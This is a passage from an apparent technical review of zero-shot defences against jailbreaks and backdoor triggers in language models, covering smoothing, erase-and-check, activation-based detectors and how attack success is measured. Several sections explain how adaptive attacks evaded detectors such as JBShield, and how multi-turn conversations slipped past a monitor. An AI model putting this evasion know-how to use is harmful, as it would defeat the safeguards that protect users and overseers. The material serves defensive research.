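The paper prints C(M, i) instead of C(mₛ, i), apparently by mistake, since the printed formula gives probabilities that do not generally add up to 1. The rest of the calculation accounts for the small chance that a random replacement matches the original character.

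The average GCG prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. Replacing 10% of the characters means 16 replacements, about nine of them in the suffix. If five changes are enough to break the suffix, the attack will fail on nearly every copy, and the vote will almost certainly defeat it.

A fluent jailbreak may have no such suffix. Suppose a user hides a harmful question in a long story about two characters. Changing one letter in ten leaves the story readable and the question intact. Corrupting any one short string would not stop the attack, so the certificate's condition is not met and its guarantee does not apply. If breaking the attack would take more changes than the software makes, α is zero and the vote cannot help. Operators cannot check the condition in advance either, because they don't know which incoming prompts contain a suffix or how many changes it would survive.

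### Erasing text until only the request remains

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a method that tries to recover the harmful request that an attacker has disguised. It runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt with the last token removed, then with the last two removed, and so on up to a limit d. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker appends 15 tokens to a harmful request and d is 20, one of the versions checked will be the original request.

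The certificate follows directly. Let F(P) be 1 if the filter flags a bare harmful request P and 0 if it does not, and let EC be the result of the full procedure. For every suffix s of at most d tokens, the averages over a set of harmful requests satisfy

E[EC(P + s)] ≥ E[F(P)].

The procedure detects disguised requests at least as often as the filter detects plain ones. This holds whether or not the suffix is fragile, and however the attacker found it. But the original request must remain intact, the added text must be no longer than d tokens, and the filter must be able to recognise the request when it appears alone.

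Llama 2, prompted to act as the filter, recognised 92% of 520 AdvBench requests as harmful, so the guaranteed detection rate on that set is 92%. DistilBERT, a small classifier, reached 100% on 120 requests, but unlike the Llama 2 version, it had to be trained on other examples of safe and harmful prompts.

Every extra check can raise a false alarm. With Llama 2 as the filter, erase-and-check passed at least 97% of 520 safe prompts that ChatGPT had written for the study. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, tested it on the more varied instructions in AlpacaEval. It lowered Vicuna's score from 86.9% to 62.8%, which they attribute to false alarms.

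The guarantee also extends to text added elsewhere in the prompt, but this takes more checks. The number of checks grows in proportion to n × d for one block inserted anywhere in a prompt of n tokens, and roughly as nᵈ for tokens scattered through it. Guarding against six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, even with the small trained classifier.

Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions. With DistilBERT as the filter, this caught more than 90% of prompts with suffixes optimised to fool it. Without erasing, suffixes of 20 tokens fooled that filter every time. The faster procedure has no certificate, because it may skip the version that contains only the request.

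A fluent jailbreak may not meet this certificate's conditions either. If the attacker has rewritten the request as a story, deleting the end of the prompt cannot recover the original request, because its wording is nowhere in the prompt. The filter might still classify the story as harmful, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

### Voting over rewrites that keep the meaning

Semantic smoothing also takes a vote, but it rewrites the copies instead of corrupting individual characters. Ji and colleagues asked a model to make one of seven changes to each copy: correct the spelling, change the verbs to the past tense, substitute synonyms, translate it into French, summarise it, paraphrase it, or format it in markdown. A summary might remove the fictional setting of a jailbreak and leave the harmful question, which the target model would then recognise.

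They tested three ways to choose the changes. The first uses the same change for every copy, the second picks changes at random, and the third uses a small network to choose them for each prompt. Only the first two are zero-shot, because the network was trained on jailbreaks made with GCG and PAIR. The table gives results for Vicuna 13B on 50 harmful requests. The attacks had been developed against the undefended model.

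| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.9% |
| One paraphrase | 20% | 36% | 50% | 72.2% |
| SmoothLLM, scattered replacements | 0% | 46% | 56% | 58.7% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 10% | 2% | 62.8% |
| Semantic smoothing, summaries only | 4% | 28% | 28% | 63.1% |
| Semantic smoothing, random changes | 8% | 44% | 44% | 68.2% |
| Semantic smoothing, trained choice | 2% | 20% | 26% | 84.4% |

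Summarising protected best of the zero-shot versions but lowered the AlpacaEval score by nearly 24 points. Training mainly reduced the loss of quality for ordinary users. The trained network tended to apply summaries to attacks and light corrections to harmless prompts. Against AutoDAN, which was not in its training data, the trained version did only slightly better than summaries alone.

The rewrites also suggested that GCG's suffixes, though gibberish to a reader, can work partly as instructions to the model. Vicuna paraphrased one suffix as a request for a humorous answer using mathematics, and its answer to the original prompt had been humorous and mathematical. Ji and colleagues showed people one answer and two paraphrased prompts, and asked which prompt had produced it. The participants chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 83 of 100 paraphrased prompts,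 the researchers recognised a strategy also found in readable jailbreaks, such as asking for a particular output format.

More recent work has continued to train this kind of defence on attacks. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary search over jailbreak prompts to learn where to insert punctuation, so their method is not zero-shot. The rule alters the prompt once and needs no vote or retraining of the target. Across 33 open-weight models and 22 types of attack, it lowered the most common harm score from 10 out of 10 to 2. The average score on harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. Some attacks still produced very harmful answers, and the researchers did not test the rule against attackers who adapt to it.

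### An audit with fluent prompts

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) asked whether these defences work when an attack has no odd string to remove. They tested six defences on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, run on a local workstation. The main test used 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly collected from more than 40 public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and academic papers. The prompts included role-play, hypothetical scenarios and rewordings. The whole study produced 13,800 evaluation records.

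For each defence, the researchers identified an assumption that semantic attacks should break, and wrote down what they expected to see before they examined the results:

- **SmoothLLM** would do no better than the undefended model, because changing a few characters does not change the meaning of a story.
- **Erase-and-check** would have the same attack success rate however much text it removed, because the harmful intent runs through the whole prompt.
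- **Self-denoised smoothing**, which hides 30% of the words, asks the model to fill them in and takes a vote, would rebuild the attack from its context.
- **Semantic smoothing** would do no better than the undefended model, because the rewrites are designed to keep the meaning.
- **Perplexity filtering** would detect almost nothing, because the attacks are fluent.
- **A sequential monitor**, which watches for growing signs of harm in a conversation, would seldom raise an alarm, because each message looks harmless.

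Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, and three people checked a sample of its decisions. The table gives the attack success rates for the five single-turn defences.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
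| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% | 11% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% | 52% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% | 10.7% | 16.0% | 11.5% |

None of the five defences helped consistently. The mean rate was between 10.7% and 16.0% with a defence, and 13.3% without one. In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, the rate was higher than for the undefended model.

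The perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records across five thresholds. This agrees with Alon and Kamfonas, who developed the method and had said that it misses prompts written by people. Erase-and-check gave a mean rate of 13.16% whether it removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the tokens. At 50%, it deleted an average of 198 tokens from each prompt without exposing any part that the filter recognised better.

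Other predictions were less precise. Pratap and colleagues expected self-denoised smoothing to add noise without giving real protection, but it cut Granite's rate from 56% to 28%. They attribute the drop to the random loss of role-play details that Granite had relied on. That may be right, but a prediction of "noise" is hard to disprove because it could fit either a rise or a fall.

The 11 increases are weaker evidence that defences cause harm than they appear. In their original designs, a perplexity filter and erase-and-check can block a prompt but don't change what the target model reads, so they should not make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Yet five of the 11 increases occurred with these two methods, including DeepSeek's rise from 0% to 11%. These five more likely came from random variation between runs or from a difference in how the researchers implemented the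 methods.

SmoothLLM changes the prompt, so it could plausibly weaken a refusal, as retokenisation did on Vicuna. Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% is the largest increase in the table, with a p-value of about 0.03. But the researchers made 30 comparisons without correcting for their number, and chance would produce one or two p-values below 0.05. They also used a test that treats the two sets of results as independent, although both came from the same 100 prompts. The fall on Granite under self-denoised smoothing has much stronger statistical support, with a p-value below 0.001.

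The choice of models also left little room for improvement, because four of the six refused all 100 single-turn attacks without a defence. Every success in the undefended test came from Phi-4 or Granite. Their combined attack success rate was 40% without a defence, 31.5% with either erase-and-check or the perplexity filter, and 47.25% with semantic smoothing. The audit therefore gives limited evidence of how much, if at all, the defences help, and the low rates on the other models mostly reflect their own refusals. Except for the monitor, the audit did not measure how often the defences block harmless requests.

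Pratap and colleagues tested the monitor separately on 6,000 four-turn conversations that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps. After each turn i, the monitor updated a running total,

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ),

where ℓᵢ is positive if the turn looks more like part of an attack than a harmless conversation. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. The published method did not specify how to combine evidence from different turns, so the researchers supplied this rule themselves.

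Attackers succeeded in 42.1% of the conversations, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 12.1% of those. It raised one slightly more often, in 15.1% of conversations, when the attack failed. DeepSeek, which had refused every single-turn attack with no defence in place, was jailbroken in 75.7% of the conversations.

The 42.1% rate is not comparable with the single-turn figures because the attacks were different. The monitor missed most successful attacks, but whether it reduced attack success is unknown because the same conversations were not tested without a monitor.

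### Triggers planted during training

Altering or probing the text can also help against a backdoor, although the operator usually does not know the trigger. Paraphrasing might happen to remove a trigger that is a rare phrase, but it may preserve one that is an ordinary sentence or a style of writing.

BEAT detects prompts that contain the trigger for a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals. The operator keeps a probe, a plainly harmful request that the model normally refuses. Before answering a user, the software joins the user's prompt to the probe and compares the model's replies with its usual replies to the probe alone. A harmless prompt should change the replies little, but one containing the trigger should make the model stop refusing the probe. This lets the software detect triggers it has never seen before.

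BEAT needs no training, no access to the weights and no examples of the trigger. It is zero-shot if the operator sets its threshold on clean prompts alone. However, it depends on the trigger changing how often the model refuses, so it is not suited to triggers that make a model write insecure code or give a false product rating.

Defensive demonstrations are correctly solved examples of the user's task, placed before the input. Suppose a trigger makes a model label every film review as positive. The operator could add several trustworthy, correctly labelled reviews, in the hope that the model will follow their pattern instead of the trigger. This also counts as a zero-shot defence because it leaves the weights unchanged and uses no examples of the attack, although the prompt itself is few-shot. It suits classification and other tasks with known correct answers better than open-ended conversation,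 where an operator may have no clean examples that match the user's request.

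## What can a model's internal signals reveal without training on attacks?

A fluent jailbreak can look like ordinary text and still change how a model processes a harmful request. Some defences therefore examine the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt, and others adjust those numbers while it writes the answer. None changes the model's weights, but most need example prompts to establish what is normal, and some need example jailbreaks.

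### The refusal direction

Llama 3 8B processes text through 32 layers. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to the token's hidden state, or list of numbers. These numbers are also called activations. Because a list of numbers also describes a point in space, researchers can measure the direction that leads from harmless prompts to harmful ones. At a given layer, they average the activations at the last token of many prompts of each kind and subtract:

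r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless).

Arditi and colleagues found that this direction helps control refusal in 13 open chat models. Adding the direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that the same work found that GCG suffixes succeed by suppressing this direction, so the change may be detectable.

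Jailbreaks may also add a signal of their own. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared Mistral 7B's internal signals for harmful and harmless prompts and looked up the words closest to the difference, which included "caution" and "warning". GCG prompts gave similar words, which fits Ding and colleagues' finding that models often detect harm in requests they still answer. The difference between some jailbreaks and plain harmful requests gave words such as "sure" and "yes". Other results were harder to interpret. For Puzzler, an attack that only hints at the request, the words that should have indicated harm included "bekan" and "pdata".

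### Checking for harm and for a jailbreak

JBShield measures a "toxic" direction, from harmless to harmful prompts, and a "jailbreak" direction, from harmful prompts to jailbreaks. It flags a prompt only if its scores on both reach their thresholds. A second component can then strengthen the toxic signal and weaken the jailbreak signal so that the model writes a safe answer. JBShield is not zero-shot, because the operator calibrates it on 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful prompts and 30 jailbreaks for each type of attack.

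Across five models and nine attacks, JBShield's detector averaged 95% accuracy, and the second component reduced average attack success from 61% to 2%. The detector was less accurate on harmless text written in the form of a jailbreak. When the researchers replaced the harmful content in 850 AutoDAN prompts with harmless content, it still flagged 81% of them on Mistral and 7% on Llama 3.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues also adapted three attacks to the defence. The GCG version succeeded 0% of the time on Llama 3 and 14% on Mistral, and the AutoDAN version 18% on Vicuna 7B. Derya and Sunar revisited the 0% result with a new GCG-style attack. Their attacker had access to Llama 3's weights, activations and gradients, as well as JBShield's calibration data and thresholds, and could run up to 600 search steps per request.

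Suppressing refusal alone succeeded only 6.1% of the time, because JBShield flagged most of the prompts. The researchers then made the search lower the toxic score as well. JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are high, so lowering one was enough to avoid detection. Attack success reached 53.4% in the strongest of five main settings, and 30.7% when JBShield's second component was also running. Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind did not fix the weakness, and attacks still succeeded against the detector between 43.6% and 64.1% of the time.

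The 53.4% figure is a share of the 88 requests for which the search produced a suffix, so the attack worked on 47 of the original 100. A simpler attack that lowered only the toxic score also worked on 47. These counts suggest that explicitly suppressing refusal added little, although Derya and Sunar conclude that a successful attack needs to both suppress refusal and evade the detector.

### A detector without jailbreak examples

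Derya and Sunar's replacement, representation trajectory verification (RTV), compares a prompt with both harmless and plainly harmful ones. It measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives a "fingerprint" f of 15 numbers. It then calculates the fingerprint's distance from each group:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

Here μ is the group's average fingerprint, and Σ describes how the 15 numbers vary, individually and together. The same departure from the average therefore counts for more in a number that normally varies little than in one that varies widely. RTV flags a prompt that is far from both groups. It lets plain harmful requests through, since the model should refuse those itself.

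The main version of RTV uses 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, with no jailbreaks, and sets the threshold so that about 5% of these prompts would raise an alarm. It detected all 164 prompts in a test of the attack that had beaten JBShield. However, Derya and Sunar designed RTV after studying the traces this attack leaves, so the test does not show how RTV handles an unfamiliar attack.

They also tested RTV against an attacker who could adapt to it, with the same access to the model and full knowledge of the detector. The table compares this attack with the one on JBShield's detector.

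| | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Reported attack success | 53.4% | 7.0% |
| Requests on which the attack worked | 47 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| Maximum search steps per request | 600 | 600 |
| Average search steps | 40 | 515 |

Attacks on RTV took 13 times as many steps on average as attacks on JBShield, but the RTV average includes many failed searches that ran to the step limit. Successful attacks on RTV took an average of 181 steps, less than five times the JBShield average.

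The 7% rate may also understate the risk. Derya and Sunar say their search moves a prompt's fingerprint towards the harmless group, but their printed formula rewards moving it away. If their code follows the formula, that part of it made the search less effective for the attacker. This would fit their pilot test, where the smallest of five weights on that part worked best.

RTV was weaker against fluent attacks. It detected 58% of PAIR prompts and 72% of AutoDAN prompts, compared with 77% and 97% for JBShield, which had examples of each attack. All these experiments used Llama 3 8B, so RTV also needs testing on other models. Bailey and colleagues had earlier defeated detectors that apply the same distance measure to raw activations, by changing the model's numerical input directly instead of choosing tokens. Derya and Sunar did not test RTV against this attack.

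### Following a prompt through every layer

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces MTK, a detector that compares a new prompt's activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, none of them jailbreaks. At each layer, MTK ranks the stored prompts by their distance from the new one and averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts. The average is 5.5 if the ten closest prompts are all harmless, and 25.5 if the 20 closest are harmful and the next ten are harmless.

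A harmless prompt's internal signals should stay close to those of other harmless prompts in every layer of the model. Jailbreaks, however, have been found to tend to look more like harmful requests in earlier layers and more like harmless ones in later layers. MTK flags unusual patterns with a small anomaly detector fitted only to harmless prompts.

The researchers then attacked MTK and four other internal detectors, giving the attacker full access to the model and the detector. With MTK, an estimated 17% of attacks on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna both worked and escaped detection. The other four detectors averaged 60% and 88%. The researchers estimated these shares by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of prompts the detector missed, which is accurate only if the two are independent. Prompts that escape detection might be more or less likely to work.

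In *Beyond AUROC*, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model, instead of the intended 5%. After recalibration, it caught an average of 55% to 74% of attacks. On Llama 3, however, it caught only 0.2% of prompts from SAA, an attack that combines a handwritten template with an optimised suffix.

Replacing 200 harmful references with prompts structured like SAA attacks raised detection of SAA on Llama 3 to 100%, but lowered average detection of the other eleven attacks from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Using examples of a known attack therefore means a detector is no longer zero-shot, and can also make it worse.

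The study also set stricter thresholds, meant to flag only 1% of real users' harmless prompts. At these thresholds, none of the four internal detectors it tested caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, even though the attackers did not adapt. A windowed perplexity filter at the same setting caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, so a simple check of the text can find attacks that internal detectors miss.

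### Reading gradients and uncertainty

A gradient shows how a small change to each of a model's weights would affect its output. GradSafe computes the gradient for a compliant reply to the user's prompt and compares it with gradients from known harmful prompts. It needs only about four example prompts, but its results depend heavily on the threshold for flagging a prompt. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues found that it detected no SAA prompts on Llama 2. In *Beyond AUROC*, it detected 81% of them with the threshold set for 5% false alarms and none with it set for 1%.

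Gradient Cuff measures how sharply a model's tendency to refuse changes when the input is altered slightly. The change is usually larger for malicious prompts. Setup uses about 100 example prompts, and each check processes extra tokens equal to roughly 20 times the length of the user's prompt. In Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' tests, the method caught 90% of GCG prompts and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary ones.

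Other methods use the words or probabilities implied by the activations. HiddenDetect measures how close the activations are to refusal words such as "sorry" and "unable". It caught 4% of the adaptive attacks on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko et al., 2026) instead calculates a score from how the model's uncertainty changes between layers. This method needs no training and takes one pass through the model.

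### Changing the activations during generation

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, use changes in attention to decide when to alter a model's activations. When a model processes a token, it assigns weights to the tokens it can draw information from. TERM measures how evenly it spreads these weights over K tokens:

H = −(1/log K) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the weight on token i. If four tokens receive equal weights, H is 1. If one receives 97% and the others 1% each, H is about 0.12. The defence then works in four steps:

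1. It measures H at the end of the user's prompt to get a baseline.
2. As the model writes, it compares the current value of H with that baseline.
3. It combines recent differences into a control signal C between 0 and 1, which rises when attention stays more spread out than it was in the prompt.
4. It multiplies one layer's update by 1 − βC, but never by less than −1.

With β set to 9, as in the main tests on Llama 3.1, the update disappears when C reaches 0.11 and is fully reversed at 0.22 or above. The signal does not measure harm directly, and it can rise during harmless answers.

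The table shows the main results. The attack figures are averages over seven attacks, and the false refusal figures are averages over two sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Model | Attacks blocked, no defence | Attacks blocked, TERM | False refusals, no defence | False refusals, TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% | 97.0% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4% | 98.4% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
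| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3% | 89.3% | 13.7% | 6.8% |

Most of the protection comes from reversing the update. When the researchers allowed TERM only to shrink the update, Llama 3.1 blocked 41.7% of attacks, little more than with no defence. With full TERM, the model's activations moved towards refusal on GCG prompts and away from refusal on harmless ones. These shifts match the results but do not explain why reversing the same layer's update has opposite effects on the two kinds of prompt.

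The undefended figures also need caution. Without a defence, all three main models blocked 0% of cipher attacks, while the other nine models in the study blocked at least 91%. The shrink-only version on Llama 3.1 blocked 99% of cipher attacks but none of the AIM persona attacks, 57% of which the undefended model blocked. The paper describes the test conditions as identical, but these results suggest a difference in how the researchers ran or judged the tests.

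TERM helped some other models much less. It raised the share of attacks blocked from 66.7% to 68.4% on Qwen3 8B and from 94.6% to 95.6% on Qwen3.5 9B. It can also make individual answers worse. On Qwen3 14B, it stopped 103 of 650 attacks that had worked before but let through 56 that the model had previously blocked. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks, the kind of test that revealed JBShield's weaknesses, to future work.

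### What examples the methods need

Several of these methods are close to zero-shot because they use plainly worded harmful requests but no jailbreaks. By contrast, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trains a small classifier on labelled jailbreaks. Its test jailbreaks come from the same collection as its training jailbreaks, so its results are weak evidence of how well it would handle unfamiliar attacks.

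| Method | Examples needed | Uses jailbreak examples? |
|---|---|---|
| ALERT, which tracks refusal signals across layers | None for calibration | No |
| GradSafe | About 4 harmless and harmful prompts | No |
| RTV | At least 20 harmless and 20 harmful prompts | No |
| MTK | 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts | No |
| TERM | Harmless and harmful prompts to choose a layer | No |
| JBShield | 30 harmless and 30 harmful prompts, plus 30 jailbreaks per attack type | Yes |
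| *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* | Labelled harmless and jailbreak prompts | Yes |

### Who can use them

Customers who use a model through an API usually receive only its text, and sometimes probabilities for the tokens it writes. They cannot read its activations, calculate its gradients or change a layer's update. They could run a smaller open model alongside the API and inspect the smaller model's activations, but a jailbreak may affect the two models' activations differently.

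A developer who hosts the model can read its internal signals. RTV adds almost no computation and takes its measurements while the model reads the prompt. TERM kept 94.3% of Llama 3.1's normal generation speed. Developers could also give customers a risk score with each answer. Customers could then use their own harmless traffic to set a threshold, which would help with MTK's calibration problem.

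People who run open-weight models can install these defences themselves. However, an attacker can download the same model and practise with full access to its weights and gradients, as Derya and Sunar did. Keeping the weights and the detector private makes that kind of attack harder, but fluent attacks such as PAIR don't require access to either.

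## How is a zero-shot defence tested?

Researchers test a defence by comparing the same model with and without it, both under attack and in ordinary use. The work usually has six steps:

1. State what the attacker can see and do.
2. Choose a set of harmful goals.
3. Choose attacks that disguise those goals, and models to attack.
4. Run every attack on each model, with and without the defence.
5. Have a judge decide which answers count as successful attacks.
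6. Send harmless requests, and look for refusals and worse answers.

Each step involves choices that can change the result as much as the defence does.

### The attacker and the models

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compared 15 defences under the same rules. The attacker could send single messages and read the replies, but could not see the model's weights or change the system prompt. Attacks that need the weights, such as GCG, used suffixes prepared on other models. An attacker with the target model's weights might do better, so the results apply only to attackers without that access.

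They chose five of 19 attacks that worked well on undefended models. They acknowledge that this could leave out an attack that is mediocre in general but good at beating one particular defence.

The Security Cube, an evaluation framework from Xu and colleagues, adds other ways to describe an attack. Besides the success rate, it records how consistent the attack is, how well its prompts carry over to other models, how far they shift a model's hidden states, and what they cost in time and tokens. One of its measures shows whether an attack works broadly or only on a few models:

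Concentration = Σ (αᵢ / Σ αⱼ)²,

where αᵢ is the attack's success rate on model i. With ten models, the index is 0.1 if the attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. An attack called LLM-Adaptive had an average success rate of 58% and an index of 0.16. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on six models and at most 5% of the time on the other four. A defence tested on one of those four would have had almost nothing to stop.

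The choice of model also affects how useful a defence appears. In the same study, a self-reminder cut the success rate of PAIR by 78% on Llama 3 8B but by only 15% on Mistral 7B.

Commercial models are also hard to test because companies often update them without announcing it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that this makes results nearly impossible to reproduce. Luo and Han add that a company may apply stricter filters to an account that repeatedly breaks its rules. A researcher who sends thousands of attacks may therefore be testing a better-protected system than most people use. If the researcher tests the model without the defence first, the stricter filters could also make the defence look more effective than it is.

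### Choosing harmful goals

A benchmark supplies a fixed list of harmful goals so different papers can test the same ones. AdvBench has 520 plainly worded requests. HarmBench, as used in both of these studies, has 200, and JailbreakBench has 100. Only 13.5% of the HarmBench goals overlap with those in JailbreakBench, so Luo and Han could use one benchmark to choose defences and the other to check them.

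The lists vary in quality. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions. A defence that handles this one subject well gains nearly five percentage points. Another dataset includes a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model presumably can't fulfil because it doesn't have the information.

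Some test requests labelled "harmful" are harmless. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 requests that another team had written to break AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven, and would not break it in two. When a test includes harmless requests, answering them raises a model's attack success rate, and a defence gets credit for blocking them.

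Old benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. When Luo and Han sent JailbreakBench's requests without any disguise, GPT-4o gave a harmful answer about 5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 3%, which leaves a defence little room to improve. Disguising the requests with well-known persona jailbreaks worked even less often. Three of these, each tried five times per goal, succeeded on none of the goals with GPT-4o and on at most 1% with Claude Sonnet 4.

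Attacks almost never succeeded in pilot runs on the most advanced commercial models. Luo and Han therefore compared defences mainly on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, where attacks often work. This makes differences between defences easier to see, but the models are years out of date. Luo and Han later checked their preferred combinations of defences on two newer, smaller models.

### Counting successful attacks

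A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. Suppose a researcher disguises each of five harmful goals as a story and as a cipher, and tries each version three times.

| Goal | Story, try 1 | Story, try 2 | Story, try 3 | Cipher, try 1 | Cipher, try 2 | Cipher, try 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
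| 2 | Fails | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 3 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works | Fails | Fails |
| 4 | Fails | Fails | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 5 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Papers could report any of these as the attack success rate:

- **Averaged over attempts:** the story worked in 4 of 15 attempts, or 27%.
- **Within three attempts:** the story worked at least once on three of the five goals, or 60%.
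- **Over attack variants:** if the researcher tries each disguise once, at least one works on goals 1 and 3, or 40%.
- **Within the whole budget:** at least one of the six attempts worked on four goals, or 80%.

In symbols, let D be the number of goals and let I be 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failure. With N attempts per goal, numbered n, and different variants v, the first three rates are

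Average = Σ_d Σ_n I(d, n) / (D × N),

Within N attempts = Σ_d maxₙ I(d, n) / D,

Over variants = Σ_d maxᵥ I(d, v) / D.

The maximum is 1 if any attempt on that goal succeeds. Luo and Han combine the second and third rates under a fixed query budget, which gives an attack with many variants fewer repetitions of each. The budget ranges from 5 to 80 queries depending on the type of attack, so only attacks of the same type can be compared directly.

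These rates can differ greatly. On Vicuna, plain harmful requests worked in 32% of attempts, but they worked at least once in 15 attempts on 83% of goals. On GPT-4o, the figures were 4.6% and 7%. All of GPT-4o's harmful answers concerned seven goals, on which the request worked about two times in three. If every goal had the same 4.6% chance of success, 15 attempts would have succeeded on about half of the goals. The average rate per attempt therefore doesn't show whether a model is slightly unreliable on every goal or very unreliable on a few.

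For guards, *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) separates the share of attacks that pass the guard from the share that succeed, since a successful attack has to get past both the guard and the model's own refusals. If 30 of 100 attacks pass the guard and the model refuses 20 of those, the guard has missed 30% of attacks but the attack success rate is 10%.

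### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues say attack success rates can be compared only if they measure the same thing, which they call conceptual coherence, and measure it accurately, which they call measurement validity.

An earlier comparison failed the first condition. Huang and colleagues had reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of goals against Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. Their attack sent the plain request eight times under each of 49 settings for how randomly the model picks its words, then kept the most harmful of the 392 answers. GCG got a single answer per goal. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts would be

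1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, the success rate of a single attempt stayed at about 20% under most settings. Most of the apparent advantage came from the number of attempts.

A comparison of defences can go wrong in the same way, for example if one paper gives the attacker one attempt and another gives it twenty. Readers cannot tell whether this has happened if a paper reports only "attack success rate". Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define the term ambiguously, and that the published code often leaves out the calculation.

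### Judges and their errors

The second condition depends largely on the judge. The simplest judge searches for refusal phrases. Souly and colleagues compared this and eight other automated judges with people. Five people rated each of 1,361 answers from harmless to fully harmful. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and took the median for each answer. The table shows how much higher or lower than people seven of the automated judges scored the answers on average.

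| Judge | Average difference from people |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 |
| Model asked whether the answer is a refusal | +0.35 |
| GPT-4 asked to rate harm | +0.21 |
| Judge from the PAIR attack | +0.15 |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | +0.01 |
| StrongREJECT, using written criteria | +0.01 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 |

Besides inflating the scores, the phrase search tended to rank less harmful jailbreaks above more harmful ones on GPT-3.5. Its ranking there had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking.

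Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks that stop a model from refusing also tend to make its answers worse. They sent requests disguised by 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained to comply with harmful requests. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models generally made Dolphin's answers less useful. Applying the same disguises to harmless exam questions lowered GPT-4o's scores in a similar pattern. One published attack, translating requests into Scots Gaelic, reportedly worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce it, the answers were mostly vague or incoherent.

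Their own judge, StrongREJECT, therefore considers both whether the model refused and how useful the answer was:

Score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. If an answer complies and is rated 0.5 for being specific and 1 for being convincing, it scores 0.75. A refusal scores 0, as does an answer with no specific or convincing content.

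More recent checks also found errors. Luo and Han labelled 500 answers themselves and compared four judges with their labels.

| Judge | Agreement, undefended models | Agreement, defended models |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 82.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.4% | 84.7% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 71.4% | 74.7% |
| ShieldLM | 69.4% | 78.7% |

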